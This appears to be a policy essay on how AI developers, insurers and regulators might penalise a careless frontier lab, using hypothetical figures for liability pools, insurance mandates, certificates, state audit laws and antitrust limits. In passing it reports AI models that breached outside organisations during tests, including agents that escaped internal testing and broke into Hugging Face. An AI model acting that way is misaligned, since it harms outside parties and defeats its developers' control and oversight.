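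The victim, the company responsible and what happened were all public, so nobody had to detect the incident. When a company is certain to be caught, a penalty only has to match the gain from carelessness to deter it. Yet no rival appears to have withheld anything from OpenAI in response. Engadget reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of cybersecurity concerns, but that was OpenAI's own decision.

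None of OpenAI's rivals has explained why it didn't act, but their positions suggest three reasons. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests, so it was badly placed to punish OpenAI for the same kind of failure. Punishing a company that reports its own accidents could also discourage others from reporting theirs. And a developer that demanded harsh treatment for OpenAI might have faced the same treatment after its own next accident.

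The pressure came from the government instead. According to Baker Botts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the investigation will probably force executives to testify and hand over documents. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Either could impose a loss on a careless developer, which its rivals have shown no sign of doing.

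### Promises without penalties

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Such an agreement is easy to endorse, but a company that broke it would gain time on its rivals and face no penalty. The others' obvious response would be to speed up too, which would add to the risk the agreement was meant to reduce.

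On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), and for an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess it, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

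Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Each company's audit reports go to a committee of its own board. Directors who read a bad report could dismiss the chief executive, as they could at a nuclear utility. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works for its whole industry, whereas each AI company would choose its own auditor. The published terms don't require a company to show its rivals the results.

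Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easy to see if a company fails to hire an auditor on time, because outsiders can ask, but they don't help outsiders judge the quality of the audit. Reuters mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

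A company that broke its word might still face legal trouble. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which could include advertising safety controls the company didn't have. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He might be equally suspicious of developers that jointly punished one of their own to enforce the accord.

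### Who is missing from the circle

Borrowers in Guatemala could punish a partner because a lender they all depended on would refuse to lend to her. AI developers have no equivalent supplier. When OpenAI threatened to stop supplying Cursor, Anthropic promised it more access to its own model. Nvidia comes closest, since many developers buy its chips and it signed the accord. But some developers can use chips that Google or Amazon designed, and Nvidia has not committed to turning away careless customers.

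Developers also don't control a licence that their rivals need, or compulsory insurance like the insurance nuclear utilities provide for each other. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June the president ordered a system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but this too is voluntary. The task force, created on 4 October, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, and could recommend something stronger.

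These groups also leave out some AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but weren't among the accord's first signatories. xAI signed the accord but wasn't one of the six companies that had formed or joined the Forum by May 2024. Reflection, which rents the same data centres as the leading developers, is in neither group.

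Chinese developers are outside both. American companies can refuse to serve them, but the distillation cases suggest that refusal is hard to enforce. OpenAI, for example, has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. Borrowers in Malawi could once get around refusal in a similar way, by defaulting on a loan and applying for a new one under another name. A foreign developer with its own chips, investors and customers would lose little even if every American developer refused to deal with it.

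Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken these levers inside the circle too. A company that has lost access to a rival's model can run a downloaded one on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw the copy. Ansari cites an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models have made controls on computing partly obsolete, because such models no longer depend on a few cloud companies. A downloaded model is a modest substitute for a rival's coding tool, but a developer training frontier models would still need a great many computers.

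### If one company expects to win

A company that expects to dominate the market soon has less to fear from most of these sanctions, because it expects its repeated dealings with rivals to end. It may also find hiring easier, because researchers like to work for the likely winner.

Computing power is different because losing it could make the company lose the race. Take the developer that would lose $4.5 billion if its supplier cut it off. Suppose it believes that it has a 50% chance of dominating the market, that winning is worth $100 billion, and that six months without those computers would lower its chance to 40%. The cut-off would then cost it another $10 billion, or $14.5 billion in all.

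The race also makes the shortcut more tempting. If releasing the model early raises the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, the shortcut gains it $6 billion instead of $1 billion. Without the race, a 22% chance of being cut off was enough to deter the developer. With the race, the chance must be at least 41%, even though the penalty is more than three times as large.

A supplier that also competes in the race, as SpaceX does, has a reason to cut off a strong tenant no matter how careful the tenant is. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its supplier will cut it off if it finishes its safety tests and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Skipping the tests then raises the risk by only 20 points, and it would take 41 to deter the developer. To make its threat work, the supplier would have to convince the developer that careful tenants keep their computers, which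 is hard for a competitor to promise.

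## Whether expulsion from an AI liability pool would hurt

The penalties that AI developers can impose on one another today come from ordinary business dealings. Stronger penalties could come from arrangements that several writers have proposed, such as a duty to share the cost of disasters, compulsory insurance, or a certificate that protects a developer in court. These arrangements would influence a developer only if it feared losing its place in them.

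In the expulsion example, each of the five firms pays an average of $0.5 billion a year for the others' accidents. As before, a shortcut gains a firm $1 billion. An expelled firm that needs no cover comes out $4.5 billion ahead. One that has to buy cover elsewhere for $1 billion a year loses $4.5 billion, and one that needs cover but can't find a seller loses $22.5 billion.

### A duty that rivals can't cancel

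Friedman models his proposal on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the policyholders of an insolvent competitor. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would base each developer's share on its risk, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, charges banks in a similar way.

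Since the duty would come from a statute, developers couldn't expel anyone from it. But Friedman suggests that they might also set up mutual insurers to protect themselves from each other's disasters, as many of the largest American law firms have done to cover claims against them. A mutual could expel a member. It could also sell basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards and extra cover to those that did more.

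Suppose the mutual charges each firm $0.6 billion a year and covers whatever the firm owes under the statute. An expelled firm that bought the same cover elsewhere for $1 billion a year would lose $3.6 billion in present value. But the cover is optional. A company that could pay $12.5 billion after a rival's accident might go without cover and pay an average of $0.5 billion a year, which is less than either premium. A smaller developer would have more reason to buy cover, because a $12.5 billion bill could ruin it.

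The other members would also have little reason to expel a firm. In a pool formed by contract, expelling a firm with a 3% chance of an accident saved each of the other four $0.25 billion a year, because they no longer paid for its accidents. Under Friedman's statute they would still have to pay, so expelling the firm from the mutual would save them nothing, and they would probably lose the right to inspect the member that worried them most.

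Friedman suggests other penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe and survives it. It might have to repay the others over time and lose access to government grants and legal protections. These penalties apply only after a catastrophe, so they don't punish a skipped test that has done no harm yet. The formula doesn't punish it either, since skipping a test doesn't increase a company's computing power or revenue. A legislature could fix that by adding inspection results to the formula.

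### Insurance as a condition of doing business

Trout would use a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate to bring about the specialised insurer he favours, which would have no competitors. The major developers would have to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and the mandate would bar pure captives. (A captive insurer belongs to the firm or firms it insures, and a pure captive insures only its parent.)

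Without the ban on pure captives, expulsion could benefit a firm. Suppose an expelled firm could run a captive with modest reserves for $0.2 billion a year, paying its premiums to a company it owned. It would keep $2.8 billion a year instead of the $2.5 billion it kept in the pool, so expulsion would leave it $2.7 billion better off over time. The firm would be obeying the law, but an accident large enough to ruin it would probably ruin the captive too, and victims would get little more than if there were no mandate.

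With pure captives banned and only one insurer in the market, a developer that lost its cover would have to close, losing $22.5 billion. A 4.4% chance of that loss is enough to deter the shortcut. A single insurer also has no competitors to undercut. Trout notes that sceptics of relying on insurers to reduce harm can point to some insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, and others that encouraged policyholders to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise.

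The threat of expulsion would weaken if other insurers entered the market. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions for AI agents by 2030, if the industry cooperates. They expect the worst risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system, to need special institutions, possibly including a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens) and government backstops. More sources of cover would be good for victims, but an expelled developer could turn to any that satisfied the mandate.

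Afroze proposes separate pools for finance, health care and hiring. Each would include companies that sell AI systems and companies that use them, and membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year. A frontier developer would belong only as a supplier to those sectors. If suspension from a pool stopped all of a firm's business for six months, a firm earning $3 billion a year would lose $1.5 billion, and the chance of suspension would have to be at least two in three to deter it from taking the shortcut. If only a fifth of its earnings came from the pool's sector, it would lose $0.3 billion and would take the shortcut even if suspension were certain.

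Afroze's pools would also penalize a member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused harm, by paying the victims first and then recovering the money from that member. She imagines each pool covering claims of up to $50 million itself and sharing larger ones, up to $500 million, with the other pools. A large developer could pay bills of that size, so the threat might influence it. But like damages in court, this penalty applies only after somebody has been hurt, and it can't exceed what the company has.

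### Losing a certificate

A government can protect careful developers from lawsuits, and withdraw that protection from careless ones, instead of having developers share costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a voluntary system in which a public commission licenses private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Victims couldn't sue a certified developer for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A private body could revoke the protection of a developer that broke its rules.

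A developer could operate without a certificate, so losing it would cost only the value of the protection. Suppose misuse claims would cost an unprotected developer $0.2 billion a year. Losing the certificate for good would then cost it $1.8 billion, which deters the shortcut if the chance of losing the certificate is at least 56%. If another private body would certify the developer a year later, it would lose less than $0.2 billion. Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so the law would have to stop developers from avoiding the penalty by switching to another body.

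As a safeguard against lenient certifiers, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a private body that neglects its duties. Every developer that body certified would lose its protection. Developers with the same certifier would therefore depend on one another's conduct, as Grameen borrowers do, and each would have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. A developer couldn't vote to expel a careless client, but it could move to a stricter certifier. Ball admits that revocation is a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

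The protection also leaves out some of the accidents that worry people most. Ball would still let victims sue when a developer's own model escapes from internal testing and harms outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. He also mentions a weaker version that protects developers only when an incident causes less than, say, $500 million of property damage. A certificate would then not protect a developer in a $50 billion accident, so the threat to withdraw it would have no force there.

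### What the 2026 state laws can take away

California considered something like Ball's system, then passed a much weaker law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version of Senate Bill 813 that would have given developers immunity from civil claims over AI models certified by a private organisation. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes another early version, which would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and required the private organisation to decertify models that fell short. Under either version, a developer could have lost valuable legal protection.

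Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different law on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which sets up a system for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but doesn't require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit against a developer, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The state can suspend or end an auditor's designation, for example over a conflict of interest. But it gives developers no certificate to revoke, so a developer could carry on as before after a damning audit report.

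A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, also puts the penalties on auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029 anyone who conducts an audit needed to comply with state law must be on a state register, and that the state can remove auditors who break the rules. On 18 September, Newsom also ordered officials to make recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including placing auditors inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Measures like these could give a bad audit real consequences.

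Connecticut's version is a voluntary pilot programme within a broader AI law that the governor signed in May, and it starts on 1 July 2027 (BABL AI, 2026). According to Fathom (2026), the non-profit behind the model legislation for this approach, companies whose products pass will get a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use Of AI In Employment* (2026) says the law stops short of making that evidence broadly admissible. Either way, a company that lost its seal could keep selling its products.

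The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers under such laws would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. If a verifier dropped a careless developer, the developer could presumably look for a more tolerant one. The essay argues for requiring liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

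The table applies the arithmetic to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can a firm that loses its place carry on? | Loss to the firm | Chance of losing its place needed to deter the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's statutory duty | Nobody can lose their place | None | No chance is high enough |
| An optional mutual under Friedman's statute | Yes, with or without cover | Between −$0.9 billion and $3.6 billion | 28% at best |
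| Trout's mandate, with one insurer | No | $22.5 billion | 4.4% |
| The same mandate with pure captives allowed | Yes, by insuring itself | −$2.7 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Ball's certificate | Yes, but victims of misuse can sue it | At most $1.8 billion | 56% at best |
| California's SB 813, as signed | Yes | Close to none | No chance is high enough |

Changing the made-up figures would change most of the percentages, but not which firms could stay in business after expulsion. Only a firm that is legally required to have cover and can't get it outside the pool would risk having to close.

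### Whether a government would let a leading company close

Suppose inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a shortcut. Under a mandate with one insurer, a developer is deterred if it thinks it has at least an 18% chance of losing its cover once caught. That threshold seems easy to meet, but a leading developer might reasonably doubt that its chance of losing cover is even that high.

Friedman gives reasons for a government to step in when a developer can't pay its damages, though he doesn't discuss one that its peers have expelled. The company might be close to a breakthrough in safety. If it failed, its staff and assets might go to less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors. He concludes that it might sometimes be better to keep such a firm afloat. Trout asks whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail, and lists the hope of a government rescue, known as charity hazard,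 among the things that can make companies careless.

Customers would object too. Three providers account for most deployments, so closing one would disrupt many businesses that had done nothing wrong. When the nuclear regulator shut Peach Bottom, other power plants could supply the grid, but companies that had built their products on one developer's models would need time to switch. A government would probably let a small developer close more readily than a market leader, which would make the threat weakest against the companies that could do the most damage.

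A government could avoid the dilemma by providing insurance of last resort. Some American states require insurers to join associations that cover drivers or doctors whom nobody else will insure, usually at a high price. Suppose a similar association covered expelled AI developers for $1 billion a year. Expulsion would then cost a firm $4.5 billion instead of $22.5 billion, and a firm with a one-in-four chance of being caught would be deterred only if it was about 89% sure that expulsion would follow. At $1.5 billion a year, the loss would be $9 billion, and 44% certainty would be enough. The penalty is smaller, but officials have less reason to block it because no firm has to close.

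### Rivals as judges

If Trout's insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it and might have a say in who belonged. If one of the five firms lost its cover and closed, and the other four split its $3 billion of yearly profit equally, each would gain $0.75 billion a year. If the closed firm was careless, each would also save $0.25 billion a year in accident costs.

Three-quarters of what the other members gain by expelling a careless firm has nothing to do with safety, because each would gain $0.75 billion by expelling a careful one. Outsiders could therefore learn little from the vote about how the firm behaved. Members would be most tempted to expel the firm with the most customers to take. They might hold back for fear of being expelled next, but a majority who trusted each other would have less to fear.

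If an expelled firm could keep operating without cover, its customers would have no reason to leave, and the other members would gain only by no longer sharing the cost of its accidents. So the less expulsion would hurt a firm, the more likely its rivals are to expel it because of its accidents rather than to win its customers.

Nuclear utilities could judge each other because they weren't competing for the same customers, but AI developers are, so they would need outside judges. Ball wants his certifying bodies to be independent of the industry, and suggests limiting how many of their staff have worked in it or making staff sell their shares in AI companies. California lets competitors' engineers join the working groups that advise on standards, but not decide who passes. That is safer than letting competitors vote on each other, although standards can also favour some companies. For example,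 a required test that only the richest developers could afford would keep the others out.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of the justification. They judge most others by their overall effect on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Courts can treat a joint refusal to deal with a competitor either way, depending largely on how much the competitor needed what the others refused to provide.

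In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone wires to Harold Silver, a nonmember securities dealer in Texas. It gave him no notice and wouldn't tell him why. Federal law required the exchange to police its members, and the Supreme Court accepted that this duty might excuse some conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law, but not cutting off a dealer without giving him a chance to answer. An AI pool with a statutory duty to enforce safety rules could make a similar argument, but it would be wise to give an accused developer notice, reasons and a hearing.

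In the second case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, office-supply shops that jointly owned a wholesale warehouse expelled a member without a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the warehouse at the members' price, but it lost its share of the yearly profits. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't by itself make the expulsion illegal. It also declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed.

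An AI pool would be fairly safe under that ruling if an expelled developer could buy similar cover elsewhere or do without it, but the expulsion would then do little to deter carelessness and might even reward it. If the pool were the only source of compulsory cover, it would have the kind of control the Court was looking for. A judge would then probably want strong evidence that the developer was dangerous, and might ask why a milder penalty wouldn't do.

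A state pool wouldn't necessarily be immune from federal antitrust law. States can displace that law, but in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled against a state board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A state pool in which developers judged one another would need state officials to review its decisions and be able to overturn them.

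Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act, federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to "the business of insurance" where states regulate it. This exemption covers what insurers do as insurers, so it might protect a pool that set premiums jointly, but it's less clear that it would protect AI companies deciding which competitor may stay in business. It never covers boycott, coercion or intimidation.

In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California*, the Supreme Court explained that insurers who jointly refuse to sell a particular kind of cover except on certain terms are engaged in a boycott only if they also refuse unrelated business to force a customer to accept those terms. A pool that wouldn't insure a developer until it finished its safety tests might therefore keep the antitrust exemption. If the members also withheld computing power or access to their models until the developer gave in, they would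 probably lose it. The law thus discourages firms from linking markets, which is one of their best ways to strengthen a weak threat.

### The exemptions on offer

Friedman thinks courts would accept joint audits and safety agreements that were genuinely meant to reduce risk, but he suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. Afroze wants "qualified immunity" for pools whose members agree on contributions and safety standards. Ball's private bodies could reduce the need for an exemption, because developers could pass safety information through them instead of sharing it directly with each other.

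An antitrust exemption for sharing information and setting standards carries some risk that members will use their meetings to discuss prices. An exemption for expulsion is more dangerous, because it would also protect members that wanted to remove a competitor. A legislature could limit this exemption to expulsions that a regulator had approved after a hearing, under rules published in advance. The regulator would then make the decision, and the pool would supply the evidence.

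Developers have little official guidance to rely on in the meantime. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped the leading developers much anyway, since their general safe zone covered collaborations with no more than a fifth of the market. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. A plan that let the largest developers expel smaller ones would be difficult to submit, especially after the FTC's chairman warned about companies using safety to keep competitors out.

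### Penalties short of expulsion

A pool can charge a careless member more. Suppose Friedman's formula doubled the weight of a firm that failed an inspection. The firm would pay 40% of the bill for each of the others' accidents instead of 25%, so its average cost would rise from $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion a year. A permanent increase would cost the firm $2.7 billion, and a 37% chance of it would deter the shortcut. A three-year increase would cost about $0.7 billion and wouldn't deter the shortcut even if it were certain.

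A surcharge would be easier to impose than expulsion. The other four firms would save $75 million a year each, a tenth of what each would gain if the firm closed, so they would have much less reason to make false accusations. Insurers also normally charge risky customers more, and courts are less likely to object to that than to expulsion.

A bond would be stronger. If each firm deposited $4 billion with a neutral trustee and lost it after a proven breach, a one-in-four chance of being caught would be just enough to deter the shortcut. The penalty would work even if the firm didn't need cover, and no government would have to worry about closing a leading company. As with an exit charge, the money could go to a fund for victims instead of to rivals. But careful firms would have to tie up $4 billion too, which would cost each $0.2 billion a year if the money could have earned 5% more in their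 business. Start-ups might not be able to raise the money, so the bond would have to depend on a company's size to avoid shutting out new competitors.

Exit charges suit pools that firms can leave. In the earlier example, a pool formed by contract had to charge an expelled member at least $8.5 billion to deter the shortcut if the member didn't need cover. But a firm that could save $0.5 billion a year by staying out would have no reason to join a pool with such a charge. Under Friedman's statute or Trout's mandate, an exit charge would add little, because a developer couldn't escape its obligations by leaving.

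A pool could also suspend cover for only one of a company's models, much as the nuclear mutual can suspend cover for a single property. If the law required cover for each release, the developer would have to withdraw the model until it finished the tests it had skipped. Suppose skipping them let it release three months early and the model earned the same amount each month. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the suspension would have to last about a year to cancel the expected gain. Customers could use the developer's older models in the meantime, and rivals would have only a temporary chance to win them over.

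A pool's inspectors could also report a developer to a regulator. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. An inspector who found that a company was ignoring its published safety framework could tell state officials, who could decide whether it had broken the law. American courts generally protect companies from antitrust claims when they jointly appeal to the government, even if they hope to hurt a rival, unless the appeal is a sham. So rivals would probably face less antitrust risk from reporting a competitor than from expelling it.

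Reporting faults to the government works only if officials act on the reports. It can also make inspections less useful, because companies that expect every fault to be reported will hide more from the inspectors. A pool could reduce that problem by giving members a deadline to fix each fault and reporting only the faults they don't fix in time.
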